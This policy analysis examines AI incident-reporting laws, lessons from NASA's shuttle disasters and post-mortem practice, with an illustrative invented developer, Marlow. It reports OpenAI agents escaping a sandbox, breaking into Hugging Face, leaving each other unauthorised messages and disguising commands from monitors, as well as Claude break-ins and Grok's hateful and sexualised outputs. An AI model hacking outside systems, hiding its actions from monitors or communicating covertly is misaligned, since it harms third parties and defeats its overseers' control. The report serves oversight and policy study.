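At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

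| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No. There were no known injuries. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed causes, but the damage was far too small. |
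| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, again because there were no known injuries. |
| Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Arguably |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the last kind of incident and only to evaluations designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, but some agents also disguised their commands. Agents had begun leaving each other unauthorised messages during training in May.

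OpenAI could reasonably dispute the state's conclusion. It says the tampering it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors see, and it could argue that a break-in exposing five datasets doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The conclusion is defensible, but the last kind of incident is a closer call than the officials' brief public statements suggest.

The result would probably be the same under New York law, because its definitions are similar. The EU code is more likely to apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. However, OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack, and it could argue that the code doesn't cover an unreleased model.

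If the incident had been reportable everywhere, the deadline would have depended heavily on when OpenAI "discovered" it:

| If the clock had started on | New York's 72 hours | The EU's 5 days | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when on-call staff found the message board | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, when responders opened a security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
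| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the last row. If the reporting period started on 20 July, a shorter deadline would have made no difference. If it started on 27 June or 5 July, both of the shorter deadlines would have fallen before 11 July, when agents first took data from Hugging Face, and California's would have fallen after it. But no outside company had lost any data by either of those dates, and none of these laws has a definition broad enough to make those early signs clearly reportable.

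### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's own security.

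This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well. It includes conduct that "could" bypass another company's security, so it might also cover near misses. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, only requires developers to monitor for such conduct. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect its agents breaking into another company and have no duty to report it to the state.

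OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the July incident. He has an obvious interest in showing that the vetoed bill was right.

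In November, California officials and a panel of experts went further than OpenAI, recommending that the state cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that companies must report (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are only recommendations so far. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

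### When a company breaks its own framework

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the developer chooses most of the content. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Violating the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue for.

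To win, the attorney general would have to show that the company didn't do something the framework required. That would be hard if the framework only promised to respond "as appropriate", because almost any response would satisfy it. It would be easier if the framework promised something easy to check, such as giving every model a risk rating.

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a complaint about a promise in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May. OpenAI had said it would assess each new model in four categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6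 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just illustrated.

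OpenAI doesn't explain the missing tiers in its published answer. The company might argue that it promised to assign them but not to publish them. That defence would conflict with another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a model. The complaint looks strong on the facts Nolan and Forlini report, though a court might decide the older assessments were close enough in substance.

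An earlier complaint shows how unclear wording helps a company. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general would have had to establish what the requirement meant before proving a violation.

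This gives companies a reason to write less precisely, since a specific promise creates much more legal risk than a vague one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges companies to make their thresholds measurable, but a company that did so voluntarily would be easier to sue than its competitors. The state could remove that disadvantage by setting minimum standards for everyone, as the November recommendations propose.

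California is also trying to hold OpenAI to its promises under older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face incident, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as counting 80 known incidents. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had been open about the incident and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

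### The Carnegie report

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a study of how to implement SB 53 on 10 November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments know too little about AI's risks to write good detailed rules, but may act too late if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives officials some power to check.

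Singer and colleagues argue that California's first decisions will shape the system for years. These decisions include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

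California's SB 53 was meant to collect evidence, but it didn't cover some of the most informative incidents of 2026. State officials said OpenAI didn't have to report its incident, and Mission Local found that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

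Since working on the study, one author has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another author has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves are a reason to read the study's generally favourable view of SB 53 with some care. They matter less for its finding on incidents, because developers would have to disclose more if California acted on that finding.

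The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first annual summary of incidents on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymised and combine information from different companies. If it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, companies failed to report, or every event fell below the threshold.

### Victims and the public

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victims of an incident or the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). KQED contrasts this with California's rule that a hacked company must disclose a data breach. If one developer's agents break into another business, the victim may be legally required to disclose the breach even though the developer isn't.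 The victim may not know about the break-in, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude entered.

Voluntary disclosure has sometimes been quick. OpenAI and Anthropic both began contacting victims within days of identifying the break-ins. But Mission Local cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and the public learned of it months later from journalists.

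Developers should usually notify victims first, because victims can change stolen passwords and governments can't do it for them. In its first message to a victim, Marlow would state which systems its model entered, when it entered them, what it took and whom to call.

### How fast a first report should be

Other companies may have the same weakness, which is a good reason to report quickly. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had waited until 4 August, the latest date California's deadline would have allowed, Anthropic might have started searching two weeks later. But a confidential report to the state would have helped only if officials had passed on a warning, and SB 53 merely lets them share reports with other parts of government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of a report are unclear.

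Early reports are often wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first explanations of their agents' behaviour both needed correcting. But the companies had the dates and the main victims roughly right from the start, and that is the information other people need in the first few days.

Reporting also takes time from the people repairing the damage. From January, a developer could have to file different reports with three states and the EU for one incident. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. SB 53 would also let California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The burden could be heavier for officials, who would struggle to find the few urgent reports if a law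 required one for every suspicious alert.

A report that describes an unfixed vulnerability could help attackers, and California's legislators gave this as a reason for keeping reports confidential. The risk justifies withholding technical details for a time, but not hiding that an incident happened or failing to inform the victims.

A short deadline is reasonable if the first report is short too. California's four items would fit on a page, and a lawyer could fill them in within 48 hours without taking engineers away for long. California should also require a fuller account later, as the EU code does. It currently allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to, so a mistaken first explanation could stay on file indefinitely.

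## What research on organisations says about lost and overruled warnings

A developer can report an incident only after someone inside the company has noticed it and someone with authority has taken that person seriously. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied why this so often fails to happen. Most of their evidence comes from spacecraft, fire departments and hospitals, so applying it to AI companies requires some care.

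### Why policy and practice drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations write rules and set up departments not only to coordinate their work but also because outsiders expect it. A company with a safety department looks responsible to courts, insurers and its own staff, whether or not the department prevents accidents. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule.

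Rules that satisfy outsiders are usually general and often fit daily work badly. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely because that would expose the mismatch. They leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and collect little information about results. This produces decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice.

This doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations mostly act in good faith, and that committed staff often make things work informally. A company with a neglected escalation policy might therefore handle several incidents well because one experienced engineer knows whom to phone, then discover the gap when an incident happens while she is away.

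*Institutionalized Organizations* is a work of theory. Meyer and Rowan did no fieldwork for it and offered their claims for others to test. They expected less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the output, as with a car, than where they can't, as with a school's teaching. An AI developer has both kinds of output. Customers notice within minutes when a chatbot stops answering, but they can't see whether an investigator's warning would reach anyone who could act on it.

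NASA told investigators in 2003 that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this did not reflect reality. NASA had created a headquarters safety office in 1986, after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart and killed its crew. But the office's head lacked the direct authority that a presidential commission had recommended, and safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

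Decoupling is harder to establish at AI companies because outsiders usually see only the policy. The closest thing to a documented case is OpenAI's weak escalation before the Hugging Face break-in, despite the thresholds it reported having, but one incident doesn't show a lasting gap between policy and practice.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for erosion. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the cold would make the seals fail, but managers decided to launch.

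Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), studied NASA's original documents and interviews with those involved, and concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake but not misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. It works roughly like this:

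1. Something happens that the design does not allow.
2. Engineers study it, decide that the vehicle can tolerate the damage, and approve another flight.
3. Their decision becomes a precedent, so staff treat the next occurrence as expected.
4. Worse damage follows, and each safe return makes it easier to accept.

The Columbia investigators compared NASA's record of past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. NASA also lowered the booster joint's risk rating, which had once been the most serious, and removed the joint from its list of open problems in the month before the Challenger launch.

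The mistake is easy to make because a run of safe flights feels like strong evidence. A fault that destroys one vehicle in 100 would still allow ten safe flights in a row about 90% of the time, compared with about 99% for a fault that destroys one in 1,000. Ten successes therefore barely help an engineer tell a serious danger from one a tenth as large.

AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, describes a separate cause she found, which was that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves. This fits the Hugging Face incident better than normalisation does, because different groups at OpenAI each saw part of the problem, and there is no sign that any one group watched it recur and gradually stopped worrying. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks more like step 2. The rest of the sequence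 would have followed if staff had gone on to accept unauthorised message boards in test after test.

### Columbia's missing photographs

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off the same area on about one in ten of the flights with pictures. After a flight three months earlier, managers had given a foam loss from that area a lower status than previous ones.

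Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and they wanted military images of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images during the flight:

- On the second day, the head of the photo analysts asked a shuttle manager in person.
- On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another shuttle manager.
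- On the same day Rodney Rocha, an engineer who jointly led the team assessing the damage, e-mailed the head of his engineering office.

Two shuttle managers had contacted the Defense Department to request images by the morning of the seventh day. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

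The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, which it was only in part. A contractor's manager had told one of them that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". They could not prove the need without knowing the damage, and they could not establish the damage without images. The Board's criticism was that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. People who run dangerous operations should have to show that it is safe to continue, but here the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. (OpenAI's new rule about pausing after serious alerts puts the burden where the Board wanted it.)

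Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and citing NASA's safety posters, which told staff, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. According to the account reproduced by Spaceflight Now, he told investigators that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. The same account gives a clear example of decoupling. NASA's rules required the mission's managers to meet every day, but they met five times in 16 days.

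The engineers made mistakes too. Their software predicted that the foam had gone through the wing's protective tiles. They discounted this because the software usually overestimated damage, although it had been tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller. They noted the size difference at the bottom of a crowded slide, where a busy manager could easily miss it. Even if managers had listened to the engineers more closely, that might not have saved the crew, since the engineers' best guess was that the shuttle would survive. Images of the wing could have shown both groups that they were wrong.

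On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Board judged that another shuttle might have rescued them if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day. Only the first request came early enough to leave much time before then. A company that measures how quickly its executives answer the final, formal request would miss most of a delay like this one.

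The Board's findings closely resembled Vaughan's, but they don't independently confirm her theory. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she was invited to take part in the investigation.

### Who should be in command

Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates the study of these "high-reliability organisations" to the mid-1980s, when she and colleagues at Berkeley began examining them. One of the field's best-known ideas is deference to expertise, which means that in an emergency, decisions should move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The Columbia investigators likewise thought that a reliable organisation can switch between central and local control as circumstances require.

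The incident command system, which many technology companies have borrowed, seems at first to conflict with this. It has fixed roles and a strict chain of command, and bureaucracies have a reputation for being slow. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The incident command system*, studied a fire department to find out how such a rigid system coped with fires that change by the minute. They identified three explanations:

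- Commanders can quickly add roles, drop them, or move authority to someone with the right skills.
- Firefighters may improvise within agreed limits.
- Everyone works to maintain a shared picture of the situation.

The system's rigid parts make its flexible parts safer, because people can swap roles without confusion when they know exactly who holds each one. But Bigley and Roberts studied only one department's use of the system, so they couldn't show that these features distinguish good departments from bad ones.

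Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, in *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), studied teams that form and dissolve even faster. They spent roughly 250 hours at a trauma centre watching staff treat about 175 patients, and interviewed 33 of its doctors and nurses. A team gathers when a patient arrives, often includes people who have never worked together, and usually finishes within an hour.

A senior surgeon, a "fellow" (a qualified doctor doing an extra year of training) or a less experienced resident can lead such a team, but only one of them actively leads at any moment. A senior doctor can hand the lead to a junior one and take it back at will, but a junior can never take it from a senior.

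In one case, the surgeon sat about eight feet from a car-crash victim, with some paperwork, while the fellow directed the treatment. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon walked over, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and went back to his chair. Another fellow said that juniors get enough freedom to make their own mistakes but not enough to harm the patient.

Klein and colleagues suggest that sharing command this way lets novices learn without endangering patients. They didn't compare teams or measure whether patients did better. They also asked the second group of interviewees to comment on their early conclusions, which may have encouraged people to agree. Their study is good evidence of how these teams share command, but weak evidence that doing so saves lives.

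An AI company could copy the handover. An infrastructure engineer commanding the response to a strange outage could pass command to a safety researcher once the model's behaviour turns out to be the cause, as long as everyone hears who is now in charge.

It is riskier for an AI company to copy the right to take back command. The person with the most authority at the trauma centre also has the most expertise, but at an AI company these are often different people. An executive who overrules investigators, as OpenAI's senior managers reportedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, may have read less of the evidence than the investigators have. The company could let executives take over but require them to hear the investigators first and record their reasons.

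### Why staff stay silent

A company can't defer to an expert who says nothing. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, asked why employees keep quiet even when nobody has threatened them. In four studies, using interviews and surveys, they identified five beliefs that people often take for granted:

- Criticising a process will offend the boss responsible for it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
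- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more often, even when the researchers controlled for other influences. The evidence relies partly on people's own accounts, and it can't fully show that the beliefs cause silence. But the beliefs fit the Columbia case well. Rocha would not bypass his managers, and his team thought it lacked the proof it needed. Some of the engineers also told investigators that they feared ridicule.

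If people bring such beliefs with them from earlier jobs, an executive who announces that her door is always open will change less than she expects. Asking a particular person a direct question probably works better. At the trauma centre, a fellow might ask the resident which x-rays he wants, which gives the resident an opening to say he is unsure. After the accident, NASA's managers said that worried engineers had a duty to speak up. The Board replied that the managers had perhaps a greater duty to make that possible, and that they had failed to hear the engineers partly because they hadn't asked them.

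In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into their companies' AI products. They found that policies, practices and results were decoupled, much as Meyer and Rowan had described. Companies put product launches first, and ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics they used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Employees who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

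In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about software engineers' ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Many engineers could identify a problem but lacked the power to fix it, partly because they feared for their own position and partly because of their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems is not enough.

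Both studies came out before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks and well before SB 53 protected some whistleblowers. They cover slow arguments about products more than emergencies, and frustrated people may have been more willing to be interviewed. The problem with numbers was still there in 2025, when expert testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o ran into it. Interviews with current on-call staff and abuse investigators would show how many of the other problems remain.

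### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure spreads to the next part before people can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

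Large groups of AI agents seem to fit this description. The 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident could have formed more than 719,000 pairs, too many for any engineer to have considered in advance what each pair might do together.

Researchers on high reliability reply to Perrow that good design and management can make up for human error, and point to organisations that have worked safely for years. Perrow's supporters can answer that the disaster hasn't happened yet. This dispute is hard to settle because a long run of safety is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, as the arithmetic of the O-rings shows.

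The shuttle accidents don't support the bleakest version of Perrow's view. NASA had seen both faults on earlier flights, so nobody needed to foresee a strange interaction. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories and found neither fully suitable. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that learning from smaller incidents can bridge the two. On this view, a company might not be able to prevent every failure, but it could still catch many of those that give some warning. OpenAI's agents gave such a warning two weeks before the break-in.

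Perrow's argument is more useful as advice about design. A developer can't foresee every interaction among its agents, but it can choose how tightly to couple them. It can run fewer agents at once, keep each test on a separate network, and make a test stop automatically when nobody answers an alert. These measures give people more time to respond, even to failures nobody predicted.

### How far the research applies to AI developers

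The trauma centre treats about 19 patients a day, most of them hurt in crashes, falls or acts of violence, so its staff see the same kinds of injury repeatedly. An AI developer may have only a few severe safety incidents a year, and the next could involve a model that didn't exist during the last one. Its engineers get far more practice with ordinary outages.

Clear roles and announced handovers should still work, because they don't depend on what has gone wrong. Deferring to experts is harder to transfer, because it requires that an expert exists and that the responders know who it is. OpenAI's responders on 5 July 2026 missed the importance of communication between agents, so they had no obvious reason to call someone who studied it.

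The research on NASA probably transfers better to AI developers. The Board observed that NASA treated the shuttle as routine when it was experimental. Every flight produced some anomalies, so an anomaly didn't feel like a warning. AI researchers are also used to odd results, especially in tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. They may get used to a dangerous result faster than NASA did, because a developer can run the same test thousands of times in a week, while a shuttle flew a few times a year.

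AI developers also have advantages that NASA lacked. They can usually stop a test without endangering anyone, whereas Columbia's crew was already in orbit. They can search old logs for earlier examples, and they can replay an incident with a fresh copy of the model, as Anthropic did when it revised its explanation of the break-ins.

### What incident records could show

Each theory implies something that a company, or an outside investigator with access to its records, could check.

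| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Staff follow the procedures for outages, which customers can see, more closely than those for safety incidents. | They follow both equally well. |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff give a recurring anomaly lower and lower severity levels, although nobody has fixed it or shown that it is harmless. | The levels stay the same or rise. |
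| Deference to expertise | Among incidents of similar difficulty, staff contain the problem sooner when specialists in the failing system make the decisions. | Who decides makes no difference. |
| One active leader at a time | Responders receive fewer conflicting orders when leaders announce each handover. | Conflicts are just as common. |
| Silence | Interviews after an incident find people who noticed a problem and said nothing, more often when it lay in their own manager's project. | Whose project it was makes no difference. |
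| Perrow's normal accidents | Severe incidents continue after staff start acting on warnings promptly, and some of them begin in the safeguards. | Nearly all severe incidents follow a warning that staff ignored. |

Hindsight could bias several of these checks. An investigator who knows that a disaster followed an alert will find the alert alarming and think badly of whoever dismissed it.

Marlow, the invented developer, could reduce this problem by mixing five alerts that preceded incidents with 45 that led to nothing. Engineers from another team would grade all 50 without knowing which had preceded incidents. If they rated the five no higher than the rest, the warnings were probably too weak for anyone to recognise, and Marlow would need better monitoring. If they picked out all five, the monitoring had worked, and Marlow should find out what happened to the warnings after somebody read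 them.

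## Post-mortems and whether the promised fixes hold

A company usually learns what became of a warning by writing a post-mortem. In its post-mortem on the April incident, Marlow promised to add a test on medical questions by 1 June. Readers in April could judge whether the promise was sensible, but they would have to check again in June to learn whether the test existed. Few companies publish whether they made the fixes they promised. In May 2025, xAI promised several fixes after an incident with its chatbot Grok, and it had a worse incident within eight weeks.

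### What goes into a post-mortem

The writer of a post-mortem starts with the timeline, taken from logs and messages where possible, because people remember events differently once they know how they ended. It helps to record separately when something happened and when somebody found out. At Marlow, staff read the first complaints two days after the faulty update, but the rollback took only 45 minutes. Marlow would therefore gain far more from hearing about bad answers on the first night than from a faster rollback.

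The writer next identifies the contributing causes by asking whether the incident would still have happened, or been as bad, without each one. At Marlow, training that rewarded agreement and the lack of medical questions in the release tests both qualify. The rising satisfaction ratings gave people a reason to hesitate, though they caused no bad answers.

A good post-mortem also explains what limited the damage. At Marlow, one support worker chose to pass two complaints to the abuse investigators. That was partly luck, and a review of only the failures would leave out how much the company had depended on her judgment.

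Each corrective action then needs an owner, a deadline and a test of completion. Marlow's might look like this:

| Corrective action | Owner | Deadline | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add medical questions to the release tests | Head of research | 1 June | The withdrawn April update fails the new tests. |
| Give support staff a category for dangerous advice | Head of customer support | 15 May | Ten invented complaints, mixed in with real ones, all reach the investigators within an hour. |
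| Name a deputy who may withdraw a model | Chief technology officer | 1 May | The deputy answers an unannounced call on a Sunday. |

Without the last column, the head of research could add three easy questions on 31 May and truthfully report that the work was finished.

### Blameless reviews and executives

Some research supports the blameless post-mortems that Google recommends. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) cites studies of job appraisals in which people gave less accurate ratings when they knew managers would use the ratings to make decisions about staff. Employees who feared punishment also became more defensive and shared less information.

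The objection is that a blameless review can protect executives whose decisions were among the causes. Suppose Marlow's chief executive had cut testing from two weeks to four days to match a competitor's launch. The post-mortem might list "limited time for testing" without identifying who set the limit. The incident commander works for the chief executive, so she has a reason to leave that out even if nobody asks her to. The usual format makes the omission more likely. Its timeline includes engineers' mistakes, which logs record to the minute, but starts months after the meetings where executives set budgets and launch dates.

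A review can be blameless and still identify who decided what. Marlow's review could state that the chief executive shortened the testing on 3 March and that the researchers had asked for two weeks. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, such as a board member, would need to check that the final version keeps that sentence.

Companies may also have reason to treat executives less gently than engineers. An engineer who fears dismissal can hide a mistake that nobody else saw, and the company then learns nothing. An executive's decision to shorten testing usually leaves witnesses and e-mails, so investigators lose less if the executive becomes defensive. But executives who expect blame may stop putting their reasons in writing. It seems best to record their decisions in the post-mortem and let the directors deal with the consequences separately.

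### Grok's unauthorised change

After Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that somebody had got around its existing review of such changes. xAI reversed the change and, according to IT-Online, promised to:

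- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review
- set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed

As IT-Online reports them, none of these promises had a named owner or a deadline.

xAI already had a rule that would have prevented this incident, but at least one person was able to ignore it. The company had also had a warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February 2025 Grok had briefly censored some sources, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too. One such change might come down to one employee's conduct. Two in about three months suggest that too many people could edit the prompt unsupervised.

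The second promise was therefore the right one. xAI could have tested it in an afternoon by asking an engineer to try to change the prompt without approval, but it doesn't appear to have published the result of any such test.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific Time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's account on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

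xAI explained that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions that it no longer used. To find the harmful ones, its staff ran experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions and watched how Grok's answers changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines they identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. When a user wrote something hateful, Grok tended to join in.

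These experiments are much better evidence than an engineer's guess, but they don't show that the instructions were the only important cause. Elon Musk, who runs the company, posted on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the underlying model). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces the post. Both explanations could be true, because the instructions may have brought out something the model had learned in training. If so, deleting the instructions only partly fixed the problem. A fuller post-mortem would have listed both causes and reported how a different model behaved with the same instructions.

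xAI's May promises probably would not have prevented this. The company had promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but here an update elsewhere in the code restored old text. A safeguard on the prompt file alone would have missed it. Reviewers would have had to inspect the full instructions the model received, and they might well have approved them, because a line about being engaging looks harmless. Publishing the prompt has the same weakness. xAI would have been more likely to catch the problem if it had shown the updated Grok a few hundred hateful posts before release and read its replies.

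The round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI promised in May could have ended the incident hours earlier if it had been on duty with the authority to pause Grok's replies. Grok was posting in public, and the trouble began late at night. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July. If it meant morning in California, at least three more hours passed before it disabled the replies at about 3 p.m. xAI doesn't appear to have said whether the team was working that night.

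Afterwards the company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

### Sexualised images

At the end of 2025, people began using Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. There were also reports of sexualised images of children.

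X first responded at the start of January by warning users about prompting Grok to make illegal content (Cress and McMahon, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, 2026). The following week it put some limits on image generation. On 14 January, 20 days after the first posts in the study, it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

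The fix was incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. The block reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant inside X. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users told it the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on the Grok platform. Some may have been old, but a company that blocks new images also has to find and delete existing ones.

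Two of the promises from May 2025 had little to do with this incident, because nobody had tampered with the prompt and Grok was largely doing what its users asked. The monitoring team could have shortened the incident, since the images were appearing in public posts over the holidays. But the company clearly knew about the problem by the first days of January, and it then spent well over a week deciding what to do and building the block. A monitoring team can shorten that delay only if someone on it has the authority to switch off image editing while executives decide what the product should allow.

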